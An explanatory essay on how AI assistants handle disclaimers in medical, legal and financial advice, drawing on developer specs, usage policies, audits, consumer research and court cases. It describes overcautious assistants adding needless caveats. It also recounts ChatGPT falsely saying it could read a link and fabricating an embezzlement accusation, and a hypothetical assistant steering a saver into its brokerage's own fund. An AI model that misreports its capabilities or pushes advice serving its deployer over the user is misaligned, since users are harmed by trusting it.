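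In the medical example, a user says he gets dizzy and can't see when he stands up too quickly, and asks what is wrong with him. The violating reply is a diagnosis, "You have orthostatic hypotension." The compliant reply says that dizziness has many possible causes but that dizziness on standing is typically orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure. It lists common causes, including dehydration and certain medications, and suggests standing up slowly. It advises him to consult a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe, or if he has other conditions that could explain it, but it doesn't say that the assistant isn't a doctor.

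Both replies name the same condition, and an anxious reader might remember little else. But the compliant reply is better. Unlike "I am not a doctor," it gives the user a useful warning, because it allows for other causes and tells the user when to get help.

If the man with black stools got this reply, he might decide that three dizzy spells in a week counted as frequent and call his doctor, or he might drink more water and stand up slowly. "Certain medications" wouldn't necessarily make him think of the ibuprofen he takes for his knee, and the reply includes no questions about fainting, chest pain or stools. A developer could follow this example closely and still leave out the question that would probably have helped him most.

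### What changed in 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec since October 2025 and has kept adjusting how its models talk. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A disclaimer is a kind of caveat, and people disagree about which caveats are unnecessary. OpenAI doesn't single out medical or financial answers in the note.

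On 18 August 2026 OpenAI published a version of the Spec with a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI also reported clearer guidance on teenagers and on questions that rest on false premises. Its summary doesn't mention the advice rule, but it does mention "a few other small changes", which may or may not include a change to that rule.

A larger revision followed on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document around underlying values so that models could use better judgment where no specific instruction applies. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty, respect for people's ability to run their own lives, and care. Its summary of the changes doesn't mention the advice rule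 either. thezvi compared the new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged. If the advice rule survived at the same level, deployers can still override it, but users can't.

The October revision added guidance on using what the assistant already knows about a person, which could affect its advice even if OpenAI left the advice rule unchanged. In an example Infobae describes, the model can compare job offers using priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them. In another, quoted by thezvi, the user asks for a chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation shows a severe peanut allergy. In the good reply, the assistant asks whether to add a note to the order, while in one of the bad ones it orders the food without mentioning the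 allergy.

Most people would want an assistant to remember their allergy, but taking in someone's personal facts is also one of the main signs of advisory conduct, and memory makes that sign harder to see. A robo-adviser has to show the customer a questionnaire, so she at least knows that personal advice may follow. An assistant that already knows her age, mortgage and pension could give personal advice in answer to a one-line question. Under the revised Spec, models should still help people make their own decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. That becomes a little harder as the assistant learns enough to make a good guess at the answer.

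### Anthropic's two sets of instructions, and Google's terms

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and it encourages frank advice more strongly than OpenAI's rule does. It describes good advice as tailored to a person's situation and based on care for them, not on defensive caution. It lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, if there are no signs that they are at risk. OpenAI similarly lets users change its rule for mental health conversations, which is set at the user level, but not its rule for legal, medical or financial advice.

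Anthropic is more careful in its *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. It publishes the ones for its Claude apps. In the November 2025 prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic included instructions for handling requests for legal or financial advice, such as whether to make a trade. Claude should avoid confident recommendations, provide the facts the person needs to decide, and remind them that it is not a lawyer or financial adviser.

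These two documents don't quite contradict each other, because an assistant can tailor facts to a person without recommending a choice, as good human advisers sometimes do. But someone who had read only the constitution would expect the saver to get a straight answer, rather than the facts and disclaimer that the prompt would lead them to expect. The prompt also covers only Anthropic's own apps, so a brokerage that built on Claude would write its own and could leave the disclaimer out.

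Google depends more on its contract. In its terms for generative AI services, it tells users not to rely on the services for medical, mental health, legal, financial or other professional advice, and describes any content on those subjects as informational only. Companies that build on its Gemini models also agree not to use them in clinical practice or to provide medical advice. These terms are simple and easy to find, but they don't show how Gemini will answer a question about dizziness.

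### What users and deployers have to agree to

OpenAI also has usage policies, which bind the people and companies that use its products. It updated them on 29 October 2025, two days after the date on that month's Spec. They bar tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

Rumours then spread on LinkedIn that ChatGPT could no longer discuss medical or legal questions. OpenAI denied this, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same*. Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a newsletter that criticises the AI industry, quotes OpenAI's Karan Singhal: "Model behavior remains unchanged." Singhal also denied that the restriction was new. In earlier policies, OpenAI had indeed told companies building on its models not to provide tailored legal, medical or financial advice without a qualified professional's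 review.

In Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm, like Brenda Leong, describes the revision as essentially an attempt to limit liability.

The Spec and the usage policies also restrict different kinds of advice. The Spec tells the model to avoid definitive advice, while the policies forbid people to use it for tailored advice that requires a licence. An answer can be one without the other. For example, "At 61, with four years to go, you might want to hold less in shares" is tailored but not definitive, so the model may be free to give it under the Spec while the user breaks the policies by asking for it. Few people asking about their pension could be expected to notice that.

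Suppose again that the brokerage used an OpenAI model. If its assistant gave tailored investment advice, OpenAI's policies would require appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The brokerage probably employs many licensed professionals, but none of them saw the saver's conversation. It could argue that having them help set up the assistant was enough, because the rule doesn't define "appropriate". Anthropic's usage policy is clearer on this point. When a company uses Claude to advise consumers in areas such as law, healthcare and finance, a qualified professional must review the advice before consumers receive it, and the company must disclose that it used AI.

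Neither policy entitles the saver to compensation, because each is an agreement between the developer and its customers. But a brokerage that had accepted such terms would find it hard to claim it had not been told that personal recommendations needed a professional's attention.

### Health products and the question of one role

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and fitness apps. The company said it was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the same month, Anthropic let some Claude subscribers connect their health records. By November, OpenAI was offering deployers versions of its models set up for healthcare. These models can search a dedicated index of medical evidence and cite what they find. The announcement, copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates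 & Release Notes*, says they "do not replace professional medical judgment".

These products could make people safer. An assistant with access to the dizzy man's records might connect his symptoms to his ibuprofen even if he doesn't mention taking it. But the more it knows about him, the less its answer resembles a page in a medical encyclopaedia. If it reads his latest blood test and tells him his iron is low, he will reasonably think it has assessed *him*, even if the launch announcement said it doesn't diagnose.

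The documents don't describe one consistent role:

| Document | Audience | Personal advice | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | The model | Information, but no definitive advice | A scope statement, a referral or both |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Users and deployers | None that requires a licence, unless a professional is appropriately involved | The bar itself warns users off |
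| Anthropic's constitution | The model | Frank and tailored to the person | No needless caveats |
| Anthropic's system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 | The model in Anthropic's own apps | No confident recommendations on law or money | "Not a lawyer or financial adviser" |
| Google's terms | Users | None that users should rely on | In the terms themselves |

Developers tend to ask their models to be useful and their users not to rely on them too much. Some of this is reasonable, since a hospital can also train its staff to be welcoming while its consent forms list the risks. It becomes a problem when a company uses one document to attract people and another to reject their complaints. Someone who has heard that Claude gives frank advice tailored to her, or that ChatGPT can read her medical records, has some reason to rely on the answers, and a sentence in the terms telling her not to is a weak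 defense for the company.

### How often assistants disclaim

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often AI models from 2022 to 2025 included medical disclaimers in their answers. The study gave language models 500 medical questions, and gave models that can read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 pictures of skin conditions. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 0.97 percent in 2025 for the written questions, and from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025 for the images.

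That is a steep fall, but the study counted only statements about the model's own limits, such as that it isn't qualified to give medical advice. It did not count advice to see a doctor, so OpenAI's compliant reply about dizziness would have scored as having no disclaimer, although it tells the user when to consult one. The figures are good evidence that statements about the model's limits became rare, but they don't show that models stopped referring people to doctors or became less cautious in general.

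*Curbside Chatbots* counted referrals (85 percent) and scope statements (11 percent) separately. Its questions were all about mental health. The researchers wrote 19 short cases involving conditions such as depression, insomnia and alcohol use disorder, and told each one in the voice of a clinician, a worried relative and the patient. Each case came with five questions, and 41 models from eight developers answered every version three times, producing the 35,055 responses. A language model then classified the answers.

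The models recommended a professional in 95 percent of their answers to patients and relatives, but in only 66 percent of their answers to clinicians. They included scope statements in 14 percent of answers to the first group and 6 percent of answers to the second. It is reasonable to refer clinicians to a professional less often, but the researchers also wrote the clinicians' questions in the clipped style of a medical chart and the patients' questions with spelling mistakes, so the models may have been responding partly to style. Nobody verified that the person asking was a clinician, so a patient who copied the wording of his own medical notes might get the clinician's answer.

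The differences between models were even larger. Twenty-one of them gave a scope statement in fewer than 2 percent of their answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91 percent. The researchers found no clear pattern across developers or generations. Even so, some product lines show a fall in scope statements with hardly any change in referrals. These are the rates for questions in the patient's voice:

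| Older and newer model | Recommended a professional | Gave a scope statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94%, then 100% | 12%, then 0% |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98%, then 93% | 31%, then 1% |
| xAI: Grok 4.3, Grok 4.6 | 98%, then 100% | 56%, then 40% |
| Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 | 95%, then 94% | 2%, then 3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol never told a patient that it wasn't a doctor, but it always recommended a professional. It therefore complied fully with OpenAI's rule on disclaimers, because the rule's "and/or" makes either one sufficient. This behavior is also consistent with the fall in disclaimers that Sharma and her colleagues found, since a model that behaves this way could score close to zero in their study.

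The 85 percent figure is uncertain. Human coders checked a sample of 200 responses and found a referral in 74 percent of them, whereas the language model had found one in 85 percent. The coders agreed with each other about referrals in only 77 percent of responses, presumably because it isn't obvious whether a phrase like "your doctor may suggest" counts as advice to see a doctor. They agreed about whether a response contained a scope statement in 93 percent.

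The researchers also sent their questions straight to the models, without a system prompt. The results show how the models behave by default, but not how they behave in the Claude app, where Anthropic may add its own instructions, or in a brokerage's app. The study covers only mental health, so it can't show how often assistants give disclaimers when someone asks about a fund.

### What the models recommend and what they leave out

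The audit also found that the models readily recommended treatments. All 41 recommended dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured form of talking therapy, for borderline personality disorder, and it appeared in 98.5 percent of the relevant answers. Such an answer gives the user a specific treatment to ask for, even if it ends by referring her to a professional.

However, patients got less information than clinicians. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved only one drug, lisdexamfetamine, for binge-eating disorder. When asked simply what they would recommend, the models suggested the drug in 92 percent of answers to clinicians, 36 percent to relatives and 18 percent to patients. When patients asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79 percent.

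This fits badly with the idea of informing people fully and leaving the decision to them. A patient who doesn't know that a drug exists can't decide whether to ask her doctor about it, and she can't tell from the answer that something is missing. There may be a good reason to start with therapy, and a doctor might do the same. But she wouldn't learn from a disclaimer about the model's qualifications that a psychiatrist asking the same question would probably have heard about a drug.

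The models did better at warning about specific dangers. In 541 of their answers about generalised anxiety, they mentioned a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can cause dependence. In 539 of those, they also warned about dependence, gave a time limit or advised against the drug as a first choice. A patient can use that information when she talks to her doctor. A model that hardly ever says "I am not a doctor" may still give careful warnings, so counting scope statements is a poor way to measure how safe its advice is.

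### Whether models follow their own rules

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually for behaviour the company hopes to reach within about three months, and doesn't claim that its models always follow it. Training can lag behind the text, miss unusual situations or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour. OpenAI has published tests that compare its models with the Spec, and it believes they show real improvement over time. But OpenAI designed both the rules and the tests, so outside checks are valuable.

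*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow their developers' published guidelines. It broke the guidelines into more than 100 separate statements, generated prompts to test each one, and ran them on 16 models from six developers. Models from the same developers then judged whether the answers complied, on the reasoning that a developer's model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when another of that developer's models is the judge. The study found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. That figure covers the guidelines in general and doesn't show how often models break the advice rule. The judging model may also share its developer's blind spots and so miss some violations.

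Zhang, Sleight, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in the rules themselves. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, they generated a very large number of requests that force a model to choose between two reasonable principles, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 cases. The researchers then used several models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's Spec, and found only moderate agreement between their verdicts. The verdicts differed, for example, on whether a disclaimer was enough to make a reply compliant.

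Even careful evaluators could disagree about how to apply the advice rule, though these evaluators may also have been poor judges. For example, a reply might name a fund, suggest an amount and end with "you may want to check this with a professional". One evaluator could approve it because it contains a referral and sounds tentative, while another could reject it because it makes the kind of recommendation that should come from a licensed adviser. A brokerage trying to follow the rule in good faith would face the same choice when deciding whether to let its assistant send that reply.

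## Whether users understand disclaimers and act on them

The brokerage's defence assumes that "I am not a financial adviser" made some difference to the saver. The consent argument works only if she understood the disclaimer. When a company relies on a warning instead of a safer design, understanding is not enough, because the warning protects people only if it changes what they do. Some American courts have presumed that users heed warnings, but researchers can test whether they do.

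A disclaimer can fail at any of four steps. Suppose an assistant tells a man with a rash, "I'm not a doctor, so see one if this spreads." For the disclaimer to work, he has to notice the sentence, understand that nobody qualified has assessed him, believe that this makes the answer less reliable, and see a doctor if the rash spreads. If 80 percent of the people who reached each step got past it, only about 41 percent would get past all four. Most studies measure only one or two steps, so they can easily make a disclaimer look more effective than it is.

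### Noticing the disclaimer

Hardly anyone sees a disclaimer in the terms of use. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. If investors behaved the same way, only one or two thousand of Robinhood Cortex's first million users would have opened the document containing its scope statement.

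Making the terms easier to find may not help much. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used similar browsing data and found that a more prominent licence had little effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy the software whatever it said. They may be acting reasonably, because someone buying a cheap program has little reason to study a contract she can't change. But these findings mean a company can't infer from a sale that the customer knew and accepted the terms.

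People are more likely to notice a disclaimer in the reply itself, though they miss those too. *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes three experiments on AI disclaimers that Henestrosa ran with Joachim Kimmerle. In the most recent one, German-speaking adults read a short introduction to language models and then had to identify which statements it contained. Of the 665 people who passed the other checks, 154 failed this one. They had agreed to take part in a study and had just read the text. A person who is worried about her savings and wants an answer may well pay less attention.

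### Understanding what it rules out

The best evidence on whether people understand disclaimers comes from human financial advice in Australia. Australian law distinguishes *personal advice*, which takes the customer's circumstances into account, from *general advice*, which doesn't. People who give general advice to ordinary customers must warn them that it ignores their circumstances, but don't have to act in the customers' best interests. Much like a scope statement, the warning tells customers which service they aren't getting.

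*Financial advice* (2019), a report by the financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), tested that warning in a survey of 2,545 people. They read a scenario in which they had inherited 35,000 Australian dollars and phoned their bank. The employee, Kai, first warned them that his advice would not consider their objectives, financial situation or needs, and asked whether they wanted to continue. In the scenario they agreed, mentioned their overspending and credit card debt, and asked for an account that would keep them from spending the money. Kai suggested a term deposit.

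Just over half of the participants, 53 percent, recognised this as general advice. Another 24 percent thought it was a mixture of general and personal advice, and 14 percent thought it was purely personal. They also read about a call to a pension fund whose adviser did give personal advice, and chose the duties they thought each adviser had. All the duties below applied to the pension adviser, and none applied to Kai:

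| Supposed duty | Kai, after the warning | Pension adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Act in your best interests | 38% | 45% |
| Consider your financial circumstances | 38% | 48% |
| Consider your financial goals | 31% | 46% |
| Put your interests before their own | 26% | 30% |

The survey had no version of Kai's call without the warning, so it can't show how much the warning helped. Fewer than half of the participants knew that the pension adviser had to act in their best interests, a problem that clearer wording might not solve. If the saver doesn't know what a financial adviser would owe her, she can't tell what she is giving up when the assistant says it isn't one.

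Some of the people ASIC's researchers interviewed gave other reasons for ignoring the warning. They trusted the adviser not to recommend anything that would leave them worse off, thought the advice made sense, or thought the company was only covering itself. Those who gave the last reason understood quite a lot about disclaimers, but that understanding didn't make them more careful.

The regulator then looked for better labels. ASIC's *Findings from consumer research on ‘general advice’ label* (2021) reports a survey of 3,642 people that tested 15 options, including no label. None of the labels measurably improved understanding compared with no label, and many participants didn't notice them. The circumstances in which people received the advice mattered more. People were more likely to think that advice was tailored to them if they received it one to one, already had a relationship with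 the adviser, had asked what would be best for them, or had given some personal details.

The saver's conversation has all four features. She was alone with the assistant, in her own brokerage's app, asked what to do with her money, and told it her age and savings. ASIC studied advice from people, so the effect could be weaker with a program. Still, the brokerage built a setting very similar to the one in which Australians misunderstood general advice, and relied on a one-sentence disclaimer to correct the misunderstanding.

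ASIC suggested that providers could contrast the two kinds of advice, or state that they don't have to act in the customer's best interests. The saver would learn much more from the second statement than from "I am not a financial adviser". But an American brokerage might not be able to say this honestly, because the brokerage must act in her best interest if the assistant's reply counts as a recommendation.

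### Believing it

Someone who understands a disclaimer may still trust the answer just as much. In the experiment with the recall test, Henestrosa analysed the ratings of 512 people who had read an article by OpenAI's GPT-4 about social media and adults' mental health. Some saw no disclaimer. Others first read a basic description of language models or an account of their strengths, their limits, or both.

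The basic description did not significantly change any of the ratings, and none of the texts changed how credible people found the article. But people who had read about the models' limits rated the article's *source* slightly more credible than the other groups did. When the researchers attributed the article to AI alone, its source averaged 5.66 out of 7 among people who had read about the limits and 5.25 among those who saw no disclaimer.

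Henestrosa suggests that any information about an unfamiliar technology may reassure people, even when it is unflattering. She points to a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when they shouldn't have. People often react this way to each other. A plumber who admits he doesn't know much about boilers sounds more believable when he says where the leak is. Trusting him more is reasonable if he admits ignorance only when he is ignorant. But the same disclaimer added to an assistant's good and bad answers alike gives the user no reason to trust a particular answer more.

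The evidence for this effect is mixed, though. In July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Henestrosa and Kimmerle ran an experiment with 409 Americans. An account of AI's limits lowered the source's rating by about 0.8 points compared with a basic description, but only when the researchers attributed the article to AI alone. The articles, disclaimers and countries all differed between the two experiments, so it isn't clear why the direction of the effect changed.

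The article's tone had a larger and clearer effect. In another of the experiments, with 341 people, readers rated a neutrally written article nearly a point higher for credibility than an opinionated one. It made little difference whether they had first learned about AI's strengths or its limits. Assistants usually write in a neutral tone, which may raise a user's trust more than an opening disclaimer lowers it.

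These experiments probably make disclaimers look more effective than they are, since Henestrosa excluded people who failed the checks on what they had read. The experiments could also have missed very small effects. Participants rated general science articles, so the results may not apply to someone who has asked a personal question and needs to make a decision.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) used disclaimers closer to the saver's, such as "This is general information, not financial advice." Todkar, a secondary-school student in California, showed 52 people short texts about finance, medicine and AI, and collected 378 sets of ratings. The disclaimer appeared in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end, in a banner at the top, or not at all. People's average ratings of how much it had influenced them ranged from 3.12 to 3.40 out of 5 and did not differ significantly with its placement.

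The score of 3.12 came from texts *without* a disclaimer, so people were reporting a moderate influence from something they hadn't seen. That makes the measure hard to trust. The paper also doesn't compare people's trust in texts with and without disclaimers, so it can't support the claim in its subtitle that disclaimers "create overconfidence". Most participants were men, and most had a master's degree. One participant reported that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in the information. So some people take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, but the study is too small to show how many.

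### Acting on it

People can distrust a source and still be influenced by what it told them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, in which a misleading AI-written article affected readers' reasoning. The first experiment tested a simple disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading, and the disclaimer had no impact. A stronger message designed to reduce trust in AI lowered readers' general trust but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article's claims afterwards was more effective.

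An unpublished experiment that Cain describes in his dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, may help explain this. He and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, and accurate answers could win a cash prize. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. Others learned that it was random, and others read a vague notice that its source might have been trying to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and none of the notices made a significant difference.

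Psychologists call this pull *anchoring*. Even if the saver had taken the disclaimer seriously, she might have reduced her investment far too little. She might have put 60,000 dollars into the sector fund instead of the 80,000 the assistant suggested, and felt prudent, although she would never have considered such a large sum without that suggestion.

Others understand the disclaimer but can't afford to follow it. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analysed 3,847 questions that 1,252 people put to GPT-4 through Frank Bold, a Czech group of legal experts. About 35 percent of the questions were requests for advice rather than information, and 30 percent included facts about the person's own case. The paper argues that telling people to avoid these tools for legal help won't stop them, because personal legal services are too expensive even for the middle class. It didn't test a disclaimer, but its point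 about cost is strong.

What people say about checking advice can also be misleading, because agreeing that a check is important takes far less effort than making one. In ASIC's 2021 research, around 8 in 10 participants felt it was important to seek further information, regardless of the label. In its 2019 interviews, only some people indicated that they would check whether advice suited them, even after interviewers pointed out the warning. A company could cite the 2021 result as evidence that customers know they should check, but the result doesn't show that they would.

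*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) cites two studies as evidence that disclaimers can make people more cautious and prevent over-reliance on AI, although it gives no figures for either study. It also notes that disclaimers often have little effect on experienced users. This suggests that disclaimers can work, but that a company can't assume its own does until it has tested whether users make different decisions with it.

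### The same warning every time

*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. It may lead people who use an assistant every day to stop reading "AI can make mistakes". One woman in ASIC's 2019 research said she would "kind of just gloss over" the general advice warning because disclaimers are "thrown everywhere on everything".

Ignoring a warning that appears on every answer can even be sensible. Suppose 5 of every 100 answers contain a serious mistake and all 100 carry the same warning. A careful user who checks 20 answers will find about one mistake, and the other 19 checks will seem wasted. If the assistant instead put the warning on only 10 answers, including 4 of the 5 with mistakes, she would find a mistake in about 2 of every 5 flagged answers she checked. She would then have a good reason to keep reading the warnings, provided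 the assistant could identify its doubtful answers that well.

Users may forget a warning that appears only once, at the start. ASIC takes a 2021 decision by Australia's High Court against the bank Westpac to mean that giving the general advice warning once at the beginning of a conversation may not be enough. A brokerage could instead put a specific warning on the order ticket, where the saver would see it just before committing her money. That seems more promising than a constant banner or an opening warning, although the brokerage would still need to test it.

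None of these experiments shows what happens over weeks of conversation. Participants in Henestrosa's last two experiments spent about 10 to 15 minutes on them, and Todkar's survey took less than 10. In Todkar's survey, the top banner on texts about AI scored almost exactly the same for influence as no disclaimer, and Todkar suggests this is because people have learned to ignore banners. But each participant saw only about ten texts in one sitting, so the study couldn't track whether the banner lost its effect over time.

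Long use could make people either more careful or less careful. A cook whose assistant keeps getting oven temperatures wrong will learn to check them even without a disclaimer. Someone who has had forty good answers about recipes and train times may decide the disclaimer is a formality and trust the next answer, about her pension, though the earlier answers are poor evidence that this one is right. Investment mistakes are especially hard to learn from because years can pass before a bad recommendation becomes obvious.

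### When the adviser profits from the advice

The saver's assistant recommended a fund that the brokerage sells, and its disclaimer didn't mention this. Disclosing the conflict of interest might not have solved the problem. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure led human advisers to give more biased advice, and that listeners didn't discount it enough.

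Their experiment, which Cain describes in detail, used 147 students and six jars of coins. Students acting as advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between 10 and 30 dollars. Other students, the estimators, saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, received an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these a bold notice under the suggestion explained how the adviser was paid. The jars held an average of 18.16 dollars.

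| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no notice | Adviser gains from high guesses, notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

With the notice, the advisers who gained from high guesses raised their suggestions by another $4. The gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50, which wasn't statistically significant, but the estimators' errors did become significantly larger.

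The average guess with the notice was almost exactly right, because students generally undervalued the jars and the inflated suggestions pushed the average up. Individual guesses, however, were further from the truth than those made without the notice. To address this weakness, the researchers ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated house prices and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, but the average suggestion also rose, from $236,137 without disclosure to $255,394 with it. Cain reports similar effects on what each side earned.

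The researchers offer two explanations. Advisers may feel less guilty about exaggerating once the listener "has been warned", which the researchers call *moral licensing*. Or advisers may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect the listener to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations in later experiments, in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can reduce bias. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews experiments in which disclosure helped when advisers had a reputation to protect, when listeners could punish them, or when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker reply that lies were unrealistically easy to detect in those experiments. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but their objection applies well to investment advice.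 When a fund falls 30 percent, the saver can't easily tell whether the recommendation was biased or just unlucky.

It's unclear how much of this applies to an AI assistant. The assistant presumably feels no guilt that a disclosure could relieve, but the company behind it could unintentionally produce the same result. Suppose 10 percent of customers buy the recommended fund, but only 7 percent do when the brokerage adds "We earn money if you buy this fund". A sales team might then try warmer wording until 10 percent buy it again. Disclosure would have made the advice pushier, as it did with the coin jars, although no experiment described here has tested this scenario.

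The saver may be better off with a brokerage app than with a human adviser in one respect, because few people would worry about offending an app. Cain and Banker describe research in which disclosure made people feel pressure to follow advice they distrusted, because they didn't want to seem suspicious of the adviser. The pressure eased when they could decline in private.

However, a customer may be less likely to suspect a program of bias. In Henestrosa's experiment with 341 people, participants rated AI as more neutral, objective, accurate and unbiased than human journalists. The Debrief reports a study in which labelling claims as AI-generated could make people see them as more factual. A customer who would be wary of a salesman might therefore assume the assistant compared all the funds fairly. Karen Chester, deputy chair of ASIC, described a similar mistake among people receiving general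 advice, many of whom were under "the false premise their interests are being prioritised".

Disclosing the brokerage's interest would at least correct that mistake, and the saver would be entitled to know about the interest even if it didn't change her decision. But the coin-jar and anchoring experiments suggest that the fund's name and the $80,000 figure would still influence her after she read the disclosure. The brokerage could avoid that influence more reliably by stopping the assistant from recommending the brokerage's own funds.

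## How courts and legislatures have treated AI disclaimers

A court has to decide how a particular warning affected a particular person, and evidence about how most people react to disclaimers can't settle that. Judges have had few chances to decide this question for AI. Two American decisions and one Canadian decision bear on it. The other disputes described here are known mostly from complaints, which present one side's unproven allegations.

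### An accusation that its reader didn't believe

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for libel after ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edits a gun news website, was researching a lawsuit that involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the document, it replied that it couldn't access the internet, but when he gave it the link again, it produced a summary in which the group's treasurer was accused of embezzlement. Riehl asked whether it could read the link. It answered yes and this time named the treasurer as Walters, who had never held that post.

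In May 2025, Georgia trial judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in a libel suit without a trial. *OpenAI Wins Libel Lawsuit Brought by Gun Rights Activist*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes her ruling at length. Cason gave three independent reasons, and OpenAI's warnings contributed to two of them.

The first reason was that a statement is libellous only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. The judge held that a disclaimer "weighs in the determination" of whether a reader would do so. As The Volokh Conspiracy points out, she did not hold that a disclaimer always makes an AI company immune.

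Riehl's circumstances gave the warnings much of their force. OpenAI had warned users in its terms that ChatGPT could be wrong, and ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and had no information from the relevant period. He knew from experience that it sometimes made things up. He had a copy of the real complaint, and within about an hour and a half he had established that the accusation was false. He also sat on the foundation's board, so he knew that Walters was not its treasurer.

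ChatGPT contradicted its own warning when it answered "yes", which should have weakened the warning according to the conduct argument. But unlike the man with black stools, who had nothing to compare his answer with, Riehl could compare the new summary with the accurate one he had just received, and the mismatch gave him another reason for doubt.

The second reason was that Walters hadn't shown negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had taken reasonable care, including by working to reduce errors and giving users "robust and recurrent warnings". So the warnings that made the accusation less believable also counted as evidence of care. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. His lawyer argued that releasing a system known to invent accusations was careless in itself, but the judge replied that this would amount to liability without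 fault. An injured patient whose expert had tested a safer design would give a court much more evidence of negligence.

The judge also held that Walters was a public figure, who must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Her third reason was that he had no recoverable damages.

The ruling applies less to advice than its result suggests. Libel harms its victim through what other people believe, so Riehl's disbelief was strong evidence against Walters. When a user follows bad advice, the person harmed is usually the one who believed the assistant. The saver would be in court because she had believed the recommendation despite the warning.

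### The airline's own website

Jake Moffatt won a case against Air Canada after believing what the chatbot on its website told him. After his grandmother died in November 2022, he asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline didn't accept such requests after travel. The chatbot's reply included a link to a page that set out the correct policy.

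Air Canada refused to pay the difference, and Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation, meaning it had carelessly given him false information that he reasonably relied on. It awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The airline suggested that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called the argument "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

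Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right policy by following the link. The tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. That reasoning weakens the position of a deployer whose assistant gives confident answers while the correct information is somewhere else. The saver could make the same argument about a scope statement in her brokerage's legal documents.

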